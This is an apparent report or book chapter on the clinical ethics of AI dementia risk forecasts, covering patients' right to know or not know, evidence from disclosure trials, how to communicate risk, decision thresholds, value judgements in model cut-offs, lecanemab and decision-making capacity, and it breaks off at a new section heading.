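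If the DSI is 0.2 or lower, or 0.8 or higher, the screen shows the share of similar patients who progressed, with an interval and the period covered. For values in between, it displays "No reliable forecast. This is not a low-risk result." In both cases, it lists the measurements that contributed most. The neurologist then records a final forecast and, if it differs from the model's, picks a reason from a short menu.

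No score would trigger or block an amyloid test. Every patient would have a review after 12 months unless the neurologist brought it forward. The woman's DSI of 0.60 would produce no forecast, but the screen would flag her recall score for rechecking once her depression has been treated.

In PredictND, this design would have given no forecast for 66 of the 84 people who progressed, so the patients with most reason to want an answer would usually not get one from the model. The interval for high scores would also be wide, because few people in that trial scored high. Neurologists who commit to a judgement first may also lose some of the benefit that physicians in the GPT-4 trial got from seeing the AI's analysis at the start.

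The main drawback is the time required. Writing down forecasts for 1,000 patients would take 33 hours at two minutes each. Half-hour reviews for all of them would take 500 hours, 350 of which would go to people who won't develop dementia within five years. A clinic with a long waiting list might reasonably stop reviewing most patients with very low scores, but it should keep reviewing a random sample of them to find out how often those scores are wrong.

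## Whether the patient wants the prediction and how it is told

A neurologist can see an AI prediction before knowing whether the patient wants to hear it. The 72-year-old woman with amnestic MCI may want to know her chance of developing dementia within five years, or she may only want help with her memory and sleep. The neurologist has to find out which before deciding what to tell her.

### The right to know and the right not to know

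The right to know is a person's claim to information that others hold about her health. The right not to know is her claim that nobody should tell her about her future health unless she wants to know.

*Ethical Implications of Alzheimer's Disease Prediction in Asymptomatic Individuals through Artificial Intelligence* (Ursin, Timmermann and Steger, 2021) reviewed 18 publications for arguments about offering such forecasts to people without symptoms. Most arguments in favour are practical, such as the chance to plan ahead or join a research study. The arguments against include false alarms, anxiety, stigma and the lack of a treatment that changes the course of the disease. Lecanemab and donanemab have since weakened the last argument in the case of people with MCI, but not people without symptoms.

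*A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease* (Luckhaus, Scott Duncan and colleagues, 2026) takes two arguments for the right not to know from earlier work by Davies. The first is that unwanted knowledge can cause harm. This argument would be much weaker if predictions rarely distressed people or if a good treatment became available. The second is that the choice belongs to the person. For example, a woman may prefer to live through her seventies without knowing her risk, even if hearing it would do her no harm.

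However, she can't decline a forecast without learning that there is something to forecast. This is especially awkward in REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams because their muscles don't relax as they normally do. The disorder is often an early sign of Parkinson's disease or a related condition. In a 2019 study of 1,280 patients, Ronald Postuma and colleagues found that about 6% a year developed such a disease, and about 74% had one after 12 years. A man who goes to a sleep clinic because he hits out at night may not know about this risk.

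Luckhaus and colleagues describe a debate about what a doctor should tell a patient whose sleep disorder raises his risk of neurodegenerative disease. Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed experts, who warned that a risk prediction could cause distress, especially if its accuracy was in doubt. They argued that patients have a right not to know as well as a right to know. Karagianis replied that a patient can't agree to remain ignorant of a risk unless he first understands that he has one. On this view, once the patient knows that the sleep disorder raises his risk, he can agree to monitoring and still decline to hear his scores.

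A physician can limit how much the question reveals by asking every patient whether they want a forecast. Suppose the woman's memory clinic asked only the patients whom the model had flagged. A patient who knew this could infer from the question that she had been flagged, and 63% of flagged patients would develop dementia within five years, compared with 10% of the others. If the clinic asks every patient at the first visit, before the software has run, she learns only that the clinic makes forecasts. This doesn't work as well for the man at the sleep clinic, because his diagnosis already carries the risk. Even if the doctor asks gently whether he wants to discuss "what this can mean later in life", he may guess that the answer is bad.

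### Scores that nobody requested

People need a blood test to learn whether they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder of movement, thinking and behaviour, so they have time to decide whether they want to know. A prediction model can be run before the patient has made that decision, because it can use existing data such as routine MRI scans and doctors' notes. The European project AI-PROGNOSIS, which Saad, Dias and colleagues describe in *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, is developing ways to estimate Parkinson's risk from clinical records and wearable devices.

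A hospital could run a model on its archived MRI scans and produce thousands of dementia scores overnight. Consent to an MRI scan after a fall doesn't cover a forecast of dementia. But once a patient's score exists, the hospital knows something about her that she doesn't, and somebody has to justify not telling her. Deciding who will hear the results, and how, is much easier before anyone runs the model.

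Patients may also come across a score on their own. *Disclosure of Alzheimer's disease blood-based biomarker results in a primary care setting* explains that US law requires clinics, with few exceptions, to release test results electronically as soon as possible, and that patients often read them before the clinician does. More than 95% of people want their results immediately. But people usually know they have had a test, so this figure is poor evidence that they would want an unexpected dementia score to appear among their results.

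Developers may not give these questions much attention. When Saad and colleagues asked ten of the project's own developers and data scientists which aspects of trustworthy AI mattered most, they rated accuracy and privacy highly and put effects on society last among the topics they considered relevant. Ten people from one project can't represent the field, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the software's makers have worked out how to tell people their scores.

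### The choices, in order

The woman first chooses whether the clinic may calculate a forecast at all. The clinic should ask her because a score is more exact than a neurologist's impression, stays in her record, and can be read by people who have never met her. If she refuses, no score will exist, though her neurologist will still form an expectation about her future and needs no permission to do so.

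Next, she chooses whether to hear the result. She might let the neurologist use it to plan her care without telling her what it is. The neurologist should warn her that she may still guess it from changes in her care, such as her next appointment moving from twelve months away to six. In the A4 study, a trial of a drug for people with amyloid but no impairment, the researchers held the consent visit, the scan and the results visit on separate days. According to *Reactions to learning a "not elevated" amyloid PET result*, this gave people a chance to change their minds.

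If she wants to hear the prediction, she can choose how much detail she gets. The neurologist could tell her that her risk is above average for the clinic, give her a percentage, or show her how the risk rises from year to year. *Exploring mutation carriers' preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* points out that people who learn they carry a mutation such as the one for Huntington's disease face a new uncertainty, because they still don't know when the disease will start or how fast it will progress. Researchers are trying to predict both, but someone who wanted to know whether she would become ill may not want to know when.

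Detail matters most in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles. In 2018, Henk-Jan Westeneng and colleagues published the ENCALS survival model, developed from the records of 11,475 patients at 14 European centres. It uses eight facts about the patient, including age at onset, lung function and the speed of decline so far, to estimate how long the patient will live without needing a permanent breathing tube or almost continuous ventilator use. The median time was about 18 months in the group with the worst outlook and 91 months in the group with the best.

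A person with ALS already knows she has the disease, and a survival forecast can help her decide when to stop work or adapt her house. But one patient may want to see her survival curve, while another only wants to know whether her disease is likely to be slower or faster than average. A neurologist who gives the median should also explain what it means. In the group with the worst outlook, a median of 18 months means that half of the patients reach the endpoint sooner and half later, some much later.

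The woman at the memory clinic can also change her mind. Gerards and colleagues say counsellors need to take into account the right to withdraw consent, among other things. Huntington's services in many European countries let people leave at any step and come back years later, according to *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, a survey of affected families in Slovakia. She can withdraw completely only before she hears her forecast, because afterwards she can stop the clinic from calculating new scores but can't choose to forget the old one.

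Her decision may affect her relatives too. Each child of a person with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If a young man whose grandfather had the disease tests positive, his result shows that his parent on that side almost certainly carries the mutation, even if that parent chose not to find out. A dementia score that combines memory tests with scan measurements reveals much less about relatives. But the model may also use her APOE result, and APOE variants are inherited. Doctors now test for APOE before prescribing an amyloid antibody because carriers of the ε4 variant have more side effects. *CONNECT4 APOE*, the report of a 2026 trial of telling people their APOE results by telephone or video, predicts that this testing will lead more relatives to want a test. If the model uses her APOE result, the neurologist should tell her before she agrees to the analysis.

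### Trials of telling people their results

The best-known trial of disclosing a dementia risk is REVEAL, which ran in three US cities from 2000 to 2003. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) reports on 162 adults without symptoms who had a parent with Alzheimer's. All of them gave blood and attended a 90-minute education session. The researchers randomly assigned 111 to learn their APOE result and 51 to receive a risk estimate based only on age, sex and family history.

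Over the following year, the two groups had almost the same average scores for anxiety (4.5 and 4.4 on a 63-point scale) and depression (8.8 and 8.7 on a 60-point scale). People who learned that they carried ε4 were more distressed about the test than those who learned that they didn't. They were also more likely to say that the result had affected them badly, but no less likely to say that they would take the test again. Withholding results also had a drawback, since 16% of those who did not get their result left the study, compared with 5% of those who did.

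In later studies, participants learned the results of their amyloid scans. *Short-term Psychological Outcomes of Disclosing Amyloid Imaging Results to Research Participants* (2020) compared 1,167 people in the A4 study who learned that their amyloid was elevated with 538 who learned that it was not. Depression, anxiety and suicidal thinking rose no more in those with elevated amyloid than in the others. In AHEAD, which is testing lecanemab in people without impairment, participants received one of three amyloid results, and most chose to learn their APOE type at the same visit. *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress* (Grill, Raman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,414 people who received both results.

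REVEAL and AHEAD measured distress about the result on the same scale, from 0 to 75. According to Green and colleagues, a score of 20 to 40 may indicate significant distress.

| Study and result | When researchers asked | Average distress |
|---|---|---|
| REVEAL, APOE result withheld | Average over one year | 7.5 |
| REVEAL, no ε4 | Average over one year | 4.8 |
| REVEAL, at least one copy of ε4 | Average over one year | 8.5 |
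| AHEAD, no amyloid detected and no ε4 | 1 to 3 days afterwards | 5.5 |
| AHEAD, elevated amyloid and no ε4 | 1 to 3 days afterwards | 8.7 |
| AHEAD, elevated amyloid and two copies of ε4 | 1 to 3 days afterwards | 14.1 |

Worse news caused more distress. The average score in every group was below 20, but some people took the news badly. The standard deviation in the last group was 12.4, which is too large for everyone to have scored 20 or less.

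A trial by Hartz, Jackson and colleagues (2026), *No cognitive or psychological impact from returning research Alzheimer disease biomarkers*, came closer to what a prediction model would tell a patient. It offered people aged 65 and over their biomarker results and an estimated risk of developing symptoms within five years. Of the 341 people without impairment it recruited, 147 received results, either within several weeks or a year later. Among those with elevated amyloid, the change in depression score differed between the two arms by 0.7 points (confidence interval 0.0 to 1.3). The researchers had set the threshold for clinical importance at more than 4 points.

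They also found no clear effect on cognition. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* cites earlier studies in which learning an APOE result made people rate their memory as worse and do worse on memory tests. If that happened to the woman, hearing one forecast could lower her recall score and so raise the risk in her next forecast, even if her brain had not changed. The trial by Hartz and colleagues makes a large effect of this kind unlikely, at least in people without impairment.

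Patients at ordinary clinics have reacted in much the same way. *Analysis of Psychological Symptoms Following Disclosure of Amyloid–Positron Emission Tomography Imaging Results* followed 105 memory clinic patients with subjective cognitive decline. Learning of a positive scan led to more psychological symptoms than learning of a negative one, but not enough to cause clinical concern.

### People who choose not to find out

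Most people at risk of Huntington's disease have not taken a predictive test. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, collected records of 9,407 tests at 23 British centres between 1993 and 2014. They estimated that only 17.4% of adults with a 50% risk had taken one. Among those tested whose reasons were recorded, 71% wanted to reduce uncertainty, 58% wanted to plan for the future and 23% were deciding whether to have children.

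Some of the other 83% lived far from a clinic or didn't know that a relative had the disease. But many people do decide against testing. Their reasons include fear of a bad result, worry about the effect on children and a simple wish not to know, according to *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, a 2026 study of Huntington's clinics. Very little research has followed these people, so nobody can say whether they are better or worse off for their decision.

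This figure shows that a wish not to know is common enough for a physician to ask about it every time, but it can't be used to estimate how many memory clinic patients would decline a forecast. A positive Huntington's test makes the disease nearly certain, and the typical person taking one is 37 and well. The woman is 72, already has symptoms and has gone to a doctor about them, so she is more likely to want an answer.

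People with Parkinson's disease also disagree about forecasts. Luckhaus and colleagues interviewed 13 of the 14 members of a patient panel, and nine members also joined group discussions. The panel considered AI forecasts of who will develop Parkinson's, how the disease will progress and how a patient will respond to medication. Members found forecasts of who will develop it the most ethically difficult, because people at risk, unlike many who already have the disease, have not come to terms with it. Some would have liked an earlier warning so that they could prepare or start exercising. Others feared that a high score would cause depression in someone who was otherwise well and could do little about the risk.

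The researchers asked panel members to assume in the group discussions that the models worked perfectly, so better models would not remove all of their objections. However, the researchers had chosen the members for their knowledge of Parkinson's and their interest in technology, and their average age at diagnosis was only 44.5. The members were also speaking on behalf of people at risk, and one warned that the panel would find it hard to judge what those people want.

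### From volunteers to unrequested scores

The people in the disclosure trials had agreed to hear a result. In REVEAL, 301 people took part in the first telephone interview, and 130 chose to drop out before the researchers assigned groups. Those who remained had almost 17 years of education on average, and 94% were white. The researchers turned away people with high anxiety or depression scores, and a genetic counsellor prepared everyone else for the result. In AHEAD, staff telephoned participants within three days to ask how they were.

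A patient who has a scan for headaches and later finds a dementia score in her online record has had none of this. She might be more distressed than the volunteers were, because people who dread a result tend to stay out of such studies, or she might ignore the score because she feels well and never asked for it. No trial has tested either possibility. *Dementia risk communication*, a manual for clinics that offer dementia prevention, also warns against assuming that highly motivated volunteers react the way other people would.

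The woman with MCI also differs from the volunteers in that she is depressed. In REVEAL, the people who were most anxious or depressed before the test were also the most anxious or depressed after it. This doesn't show that the result made them worse, but it gives her neurologist a reason to ask about her mood first and check on her afterwards.

The PreTAD study, which Gerards and colleagues are running in Germany, Switzerland and Spain, will reach a wider range of people. Adults, including many who have never been to a memory clinic, imagine that a blood test has shown either a high risk of dementia or an ordinary one. Their answers will help show who wants such information, but people are often wrong about how they would react to bad news. A more direct test would randomly assign clinics to ask patients for their preference either before or after the model runs, then compare how many patients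 want the result and how many regret their choice.

Until somebody does this, the evidence supports carefully telling people their scores if they are willing to hear them, but it gives hospitals no grounds for sending scores to people who never asked for them.

### Stigma, insurance and work

A forecast can also harm a person through other people's reactions. *Disclosure of amyloid positron emission tomography results to individuals without dementia*, a systematic review, lists higher insurance premiums, discrimination at work and loss of the right to drive among the usual arguments against disclosure. It also found that the evidence on disclosure was very weak. A five-year forecast doesn't measure how well someone drives or manages her money today, so it is no reason to stop her doing either. But an employer who sees "high risk" may mistake it for a sign that she is less able now.

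British insurers may ask for the result of a predictive Huntington's test if a customer wants more than £500,000 of cover, according to *Huntington's disease*, a primer for general physicians. People who learn that they carry ε4 are more likely to plan to buy long-term care insurance, so an insurer that can't see the result risks attracting the customers who will cost it most.

Declining to hear a prediction does not protect a patient from any of this. If the score is in her record, an insurer with access to the record may see it. A patient who worries about insurance therefore needs to refuse the analysis itself, and her physician should explain this before the software runs.

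### Two charges of paternalism

Paternalism means deciding for a competent adult, for her own good, without her agreement. A physician could be accused of it for withholding a score from a patient, or for telling her the score when she hasn't asked for it.

Suppose the neurologist doesn't tell the woman about the flag because she is depressed and might take it badly. She loses the chance to plan while planning is still easy, and she can't object to a decision she doesn't know about. Now suppose the neurologist opens the appointment with the flag, reasoning that a sensible person would want to prepare. If the woman came only for help with her sleep, she now has to live with a number she never wanted. In both cases the neurologist guessed what was good for her but could have asked.

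Physicians often accept in principle that patients have a right not to know, but don't ask whether they want the result. Ursin and colleagues cite a survey of 108 German hospitals in which 81% of physicians recognised this right for biomarker results, while 75% always communicated the results of predictive tests. Some of those patients had presumably said before the test that they wanted the result, but only 10% of physicians reported giving results solely on request.

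Ursin and colleagues recommend offering predictive tests to people without symptoms only if they request one. This protects people from unwanted news, but people who don't know about the tests can't request them, and confident, well-informed patients are the most likely to ask. It would be fairer to ask every memory clinic patient, in neutral terms, whether they want a prediction. The question intrudes slightly on patients who would rather not think about the future, but much less than an unrequested prediction does.

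If the neurologist can't find out whether the patient wants the prediction, withholding it is usually safer, because she can still be told later. This argument is weaker for a patient with MCI than for a healthy person, because while she waits, her ability to plan may fade and she may pass the stage at which she could have a drug. The neurologist should therefore ask again at later visits and not treat one refusal as permanent.

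The woman's DSI of 0.60 is in the range where the PredictND trial gives little reason to rely on the tool, so the neurologist has a good case for not bringing it up. But if she asks whether the software produced a result, the neurologist should tell her that it did and explain why it deserves little weight. Hiding the result would leave her unable to disagree with the decision to discount it. The right not to know also has a limit. If a flag from the software is the neurologist's reason for proposing an amyloid test, the woman can't properly agree to the test without learning something about that reason.

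### Putting the forecast into words

Physicians have had little guidance on how to tell patients about a prediction. *Addressing ethical challenges of disclosure in dementia prediction* (Alpinar-Sencan and Schicktanz, 2020) examined clinical guidelines from the United States, Canada and Germany. These guidelines covered what to discuss with patients who have dementia, but none gave specific instructions on how to tell a person about their risk of developing it.

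Skill in giving the result seems to matter. A second REVEAL trial, reported in *A randomized noninferiority trial of condensed protocols for genetic risk disclosure*, assigned 343 adults to learn their APOE result from a genetic counsellor after full preparation, a genetic counsellor after shorter preparation, or a physician after shorter preparation. The review *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* reports that those told by a physician were more distressed at six weeks and six months than those who had the full preparation with a counsellor. Shorter preparation made no difference when a counsellor gave the result. Average distress stayed below the level of concern in every group, but the difference suggests that physicians could learn from counsellors how to give results.

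The neurologist could begin by asking the woman what she expects and what she would do with a prediction. If she is deciding whether to move closer to her daughter next year, a two-year forecast would be more useful to her than a five-year one.

If she wants a number, the neurologist could give her the 46% risk that combines the model's flag with the neurologist's own view, rather than the 63% implied by the flag alone. Giving her the model's figure would present as settled something the neurologist doubts. The neurologist could say that about 46 of every 100 people in her position would develop dementia within five years and about 54 would not, compared with 30 of every 100 patients at the clinic who would. She should also hear that the software's estimate was higher, and that the neurologist's is lower because depression and poor sleep may explain some of her test results.

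It is important to give both halves of the figure, because "46 in 100 will develop dementia" sounds much worse than "54 won't". Gerards and colleagues note that people who are less comfortable with numbers are more easily swayed by how someone presents them. Words alone are no safer, since one patient could take "high risk" to mean 20% and another 90%. The panel members whom Luckhaus and colleagues interviewed preferred graphs and trends to raw numbers, so a picture of 100 people with 46 shaded might suit her better than a percentage.

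The neurologist also needs to explain what the forecast doesn't show. It isn't a diagnosis, and it doesn't establish that she has Alzheimer's disease, when in the five years dementia would begin, or how fast it would progress. The A4 study's guide for participants included a similar caution that elevated amyloid "does not necessarily mean you will develop AD-related memory loss" (quoted in *Cognitively unimpaired adults' reactions to disclosure of amyloid PET scan results*).

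She may not remember all of this. In *Long-Term Recall of Amyloid PET Results*, most people without impairment could still recall their result years after the scan, but some could not. A woman with amnestic MCI is likely to forget more. The neurologist could invite her to bring her daughter to the appointment, if she is happy for her daughter to hear the result. The neurologist could also give her a written summary and phone her a few days later to ask how she is and what she has understood.

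## Whose values decide what follows from a risk estimate

The 72-year-old woman with amnestic MCI and her neurologist may agree that her chance of dementia within five years is 46%, the estimate that combines the model's flag with the neurologist's own view. They still have to decide what to do. Suppose she is wondering whether to sell her house this year and move close to her daughter. The model and the neurologist can both help answer the factual question of how likely she is to progress. But whether she should move also depends on how attached she is to her house and how much she dreads learning her way around a new town once her memory is worse.

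### The action threshold

If the woman's condition is going to progress, moving now would bring her a benefit, B, because she could settle in while new streets and faces are still easy to learn. If she is going to stay well, moving would do her a harm, H, because she would lose her home and her neighbours for little reason. B and H both compare moving with staying, and she can measure them in any unit as long as it is the same for both.

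If p is her chance of progressing, the expected benefit of moving is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Moving is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, so she should move if p is higher than

p* = H / (H + B)

This risk, p*, is her action threshold. The statistical paper *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it the same way. The idea goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

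If an unnecessary move would be as bad for her as a timely one would be good, H equals B and the threshold is 50%. Her risk is 46%, so she should wait. If moving in time matters three times as much to her as avoiding an unnecessary move, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and she should move at the same 46% risk.

The table adds the two forecasts behind the combined estimate, 18% from the neurologist alone and 63% from the model alone.

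| What matters to her | Threshold | At 18% | At 46% | At 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an unnecessary move, three times as much | 75% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Both equally | 50% | Wait | Wait | Move |
| Moving in time, three times as much | 25% | Wait | Move | Move |
| Moving in time, nine times as much | 10% | Move | Move | Move |

In the top and bottom rows, she would do the same thing whichever risk estimate was right. The difference between the model's estimate and the neurologist's affects her decision only if her threshold lies between 18% and 63%, so it makes sense to ask what she wants before trying to resolve it.

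She doesn't have to put numbers on B and H. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are 20 to 80. The neurologist could ask the woman how high her risk would have to be before she wanted to move. A rough answer is enough if it is clearly above or below 46%.

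Her threshold will vary with the decision. An unnecessary amyloid test would do her much less harm than an unnecessary move, so at 46% she might sensibly have the test and keep the house. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) similarly note in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that surgery typically calls for a higher threshold than an MRI scan.

### Value judgements in a model's cut-off

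A model that reports only "high risk" or "low risk" has a built-in threshold. Whoever chose that threshold also chose, perhaps without noticing, how to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

Wynants and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. From rough rates of death and serious complications, they put the harm of treating a benign tumour as cancer at 5 and the benefit of treating a real cancer at 80. These values give a treatment threshold of 5/85, or 6%. The threshold that makes the fewest mistakes in their data is 31%, but it would miss 12% of the cancers instead of 2%. A developer who chooses 31% to minimise mistakes gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight.

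Another common method is to choose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this method also contains a value judgement, which changes with the base rate. In the woman's memory clinic, where 30% of patients progress, the method counts missing a patient who will progress as 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. In a general practice where 10% progress, it counts a miss as nine times as bad, although patients there may not care more about an early warning than patients at the clinic do.

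Darmiyan tuned BrainSee to limit false alarms, which suits a patient who would suffer more from one than from a late warning. If the woman cares three times as much about moving in time as about avoiding a false alarm, a lower cut-off would probably suit her better.

The FDA accepted BrainSee's missed cases partly because it expected those patients to have further check-ups, but physicians may cancel those check-ups after a low score. The agency's summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, lists "overreliance on device output for follow-up" among the risks of this kind of software.

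Wynants and colleagues recommend giving patients a calibrated percentage when there is time to discuss it, so that they can set their own thresholds. The woman couldn't compare her 25% threshold with a BrainSee score, because the score isn't a probability.

The woman's values can settle whether she moves house, but some thresholds can't be left to each patient. *A multidimensional ODE-based model of Alzheimer's disease progression* treats the threshold as fixed for a given disease and action, and includes economic costs in it. A health service that pays for amyloid tests needs a threshold of this kind. At a clinic with a long waiting list, a false alarm also delays the appointment of another patient, who has a claim on the clinic's time too.

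### Whether software imposes values on patients

In 2019, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that treatment-ranking software could threaten patients' role in decisions. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived free of disease. A patient who would trade some months of life for fewer side effects got the same ranking as one who wanted to live as long as possible.

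McDougall objected that the values behind the ranking weren't the patient's, and that nothing prompted the doctor or the patient to notice that it involved values. She didn't think asking for the patient's preferences afterwards was enough, because the patient would only be reacting to a list based on someone else's priorities.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that such systems can take patients' values into account, and are better placed to do so than overworked oncologists. He also argued that Watson advised by supplying evidence, while the doctor and patient still made the decision. He added that the worry wasn't specific to software, because doctors had always influenced patients by how they presented the options.

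The distinction between advice and decisions protects patients less than Di Nucci suggests, because a patient can't correct a value judgement she doesn't know about. But Di Nucci and McDougall are closer than their exchange makes them look. McDougall had called for "value-flexible" systems that let each patient's priorities shape the ranking, and in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) she repeated that she saw opportunities as well as risks.

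Di Nucci ended with a different concern, that including the patient's point of view might make the software's advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A dementia forecast can avoid this if the patient's values affect only the threshold for acting, not the risk estimate. The woman's wish to move early is a reason to act at a lower risk, but it doesn't raise her 46% risk.

Physicians may be no better at finding out what patients want. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians tend to value outcomes differently from patients, and that patients' views matter more. McDougall acknowledged research showing that few health professionals consistently try to involve patients in decisions. A neurologist who tells the woman "I wouldn't move yet" has also applied a threshold, probably their own unless they have asked her.

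Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a way to test this. Decision aids set out a patient's options and help her think about them. Researchers already judge these aids by whether patients' choices match their values. A memory clinic could use the same measure to compare neurologists with software.

Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, defends ranked lists of treatments, arguing that comparing many treatments in pairs can overwhelm a patient and make a free choice harder. This argument is strong when the patient has a poor memory. But the list should show what it is ranked by, such as the chance of still living independently in three years, so that the patient can ask for a different order.

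### The example of anti-amyloid treatment

Lecanemab requires a slightly different calculation, because the drug is supposed to delay the same outcome that the model predicts, and its side effects can harm people whether or not they would have progressed. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give a formula for treatments of this kind, for patients whose diagnosis is certain:

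threshold = v × h / r

Here h is the chance that the treatment causes harm, r is the share of bad outcomes it prevents, and v is how bad the patient considers the harm compared with the bad outcome. A more effective treatment has a larger r, which lowers the threshold.

HealthDay's *Few Patients With Alzheimer Disease Receiving Lecanemab Have Symptomatic ARIA* (2026) gives an idea of h, based on 468 patients treated in Boston. Scans showed brain swelling or bleeding in 25.2% of them, but only 4.7% had symptoms, which were mild in all but one case. The study included only people who had completed 90 days of infusions, so it may have missed some who stopped early because of side effects.

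The value of r is disputed. The makers' five-year figures, which lack a placebo group, imply a value of about 20%. But the Cochrane reviewers called the average effect of anti-amyloid drugs "trivial", according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review*. The table uses 20% and a more pessimistic 5%.

| How bad she considers symptoms from swelling or bleeding | Threshold if the drug prevents 20% of progressions | Threshold if it prevents 5% |
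|---|---|---|
| As bad as progressing | 24% | 94% |
| One-fifth as bad | 5% | 19% |

Suppose the woman's amyloid test is positive and raises her estimated risk to 60%. If the drug works as well as the makers' figures suggest, she should take it whichever of these views she holds. If it prevents only 5% of progressions, the right choice depends on her values. The calculation is rough because it counts a delay beyond five years as prevention and leaves out the burden of repeated infusions and scans.

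The chance of harm also varies between patients. Infobae's *Resultados alentadores con medicamento para el Alzheimer, según un estudio* (2026) describes a study of 230 people treated at Duke University, in which 21% stopped the drug within about a year, mostly because of side effects. Carriers of the APOE ε4 variant were about four times as likely as others to have swelling or bleeding. The Boston study found a smaller difference, with rates about 1.5 times as high for swelling and twice as high for bleeding. Better monitoring might reduce the harm. Aljuhani and colleagues report that radiologists detected 87% of swelling cases with software and 71% without it.

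One of the Duke patients, Sally Osmer, learned at 74 that she had early Alzheimer's disease. She said that the prospect of declining slowly while physically healthy frightened her, and that taking lecanemab gave her hope. That hope is a real benefit to her, although dementia rating scales don't measure it. But a patient whose hope comes from overestimating the drug has made a factual mistake, so her neurologist should explain the drug's likely effect before asking how much that effect matters to her.

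Another patient might fear bleeding more than decline, like the patient in the embolism case whose experiences with blood thinners had been bad. Pozzi and colleagues remark that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. Researchers can check a forecast of dementia against what happens, but they can't judge whether "take lecanemab" is right without knowing what the patient values.

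### When the patient overrides the model or the physician

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Their reasons are that physicians help patients form and act on their own values, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that people can reasonably worry about how AI will change society. Evidence that a model is accurate wouldn't answer all of these points. For example, a woman who doesn't want software to take over medicine can refuse it for that reason, however accurate it is.

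Refusing the model's prediction can deprive a patient of information that would change her decision. Without the model's flag, the woman's estimated risk would be the neurologist's 18%. If her threshold for moving is 25%, she would stay in her house, whereas at the combined estimate of 46% she would move. She is entitled to refuse, but the neurologist should first tell her what kind of information she would be giving up. Her right to refuse would also mean little if neurologists had lost the skill of forecasting without the model, or if the health service paid for an amyloid test only after a flag.

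She could instead let the model run and contest the result. Ploug and Holm think patients need four kinds of information to do this: what data the system used, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how work is divided between it and health professionals. The woman can most easily challenge the data, because she knows how badly she slept before the recall test. She can ask to repeat the test and have the software calculate a new score. If she asks for another physician's opinion, that physician should examine her before seeing the flag.

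Gerdes cites survey research by Ploug, Holm and others in which people wanted explainable AI, human oversight and accountability. She adds that these preferences could change, and that patients might come to prefer an accurate AI to a physician they trust.

Suppose the woman says she trusts the software more than the neurologist and wants to go by its 63%. If her threshold is 50%, this changes her decision, and she is free to use any forecast she likes in deciding whether to move house. But her trust isn't evidence that the model is right, so the neurologist has no reason to record 63% as their own estimate. Her trust also doesn't oblige the neurologist to prescribe a drug that they expect to do her more harm than good, because patients have much more power to refuse a treatment than to demand one.

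The neurologist should still ask the patient why she believes the model. She may have noticed something she hasn't mentioned, such as getting lost on the way home, and that would be a good reason to raise the estimate.

### Deciding while she still can

The woman can do these things only if she has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it is needed. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso's widely used account lists four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. Someone may have capacity for one decision but not another. The woman might easily choose who should speak for her if she became ill, but struggle to weigh the risk of brain swelling against a slower decline.

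Many people with MCI can make their own medical decisions, sometimes with help. Neither a forecast of dementia nor disagreement with the neurologist shows that the woman lacks capacity now. Treating a high score as a reason to stop asking her what she wants would be a serious mistake.

To help with her poor memory, the neurologist can give her a one-page summary, ask her to explain the choice in her own words, and ask her the same question again at a second visit. If she gives similar reasons both times, her decision is probably settled, even if she has forgotten the first conversation. Her daughter can remind her of the facts and of what has mattered to her in the past. But the daughter may have her own reasons to want or dread the move, so the neurologist should also talk to the woman alone.

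Depression is harder to deal with because a depressed person may understand every figure and still feel that nothing could help her, and so judge B to be smaller than she otherwise would. If she can explain her refusal, the neurologist should respect it and offer to discuss it again once her mood has improved. If she wants to sell the house at once, the neurologist could sensibly suggest treating the depression first, because a sale is hard to reverse.

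If she waits, somebody else could end up making her choices, which increases the benefit of acting early on anything she wants to decide for herself. For example, she could formally name her daughter to make decisions for her if she loses capacity. If the benefit of doing so in time would matter 19 times as much to her as the trouble of doing it unnecessarily, the threshold for acting is a 5% risk. Even the neurologist's estimate of 18% is well above that, so she should do it whether or not the model is right.

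She could also write down what care she would want if she had dementia. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that the wishes a person expressed while competent should prevail, because they reflect how she wanted her whole life to go. Rebecca Dresser objected that a person with dementia may be content and no longer share those wishes, and that her present interests also count.

The same problem affects the action threshold. The woman's estimate of how much she would gain from delaying dementia depends on how bad she expects it to be, and she has never had it. If she expects it to be worse than it would be for her, she will set her threshold too low and may accept drug risks that aren't worth taking. A more accurate forecast wouldn't correct this, but meeting people with mild dementia might.

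## What the law requires of the physician and the software

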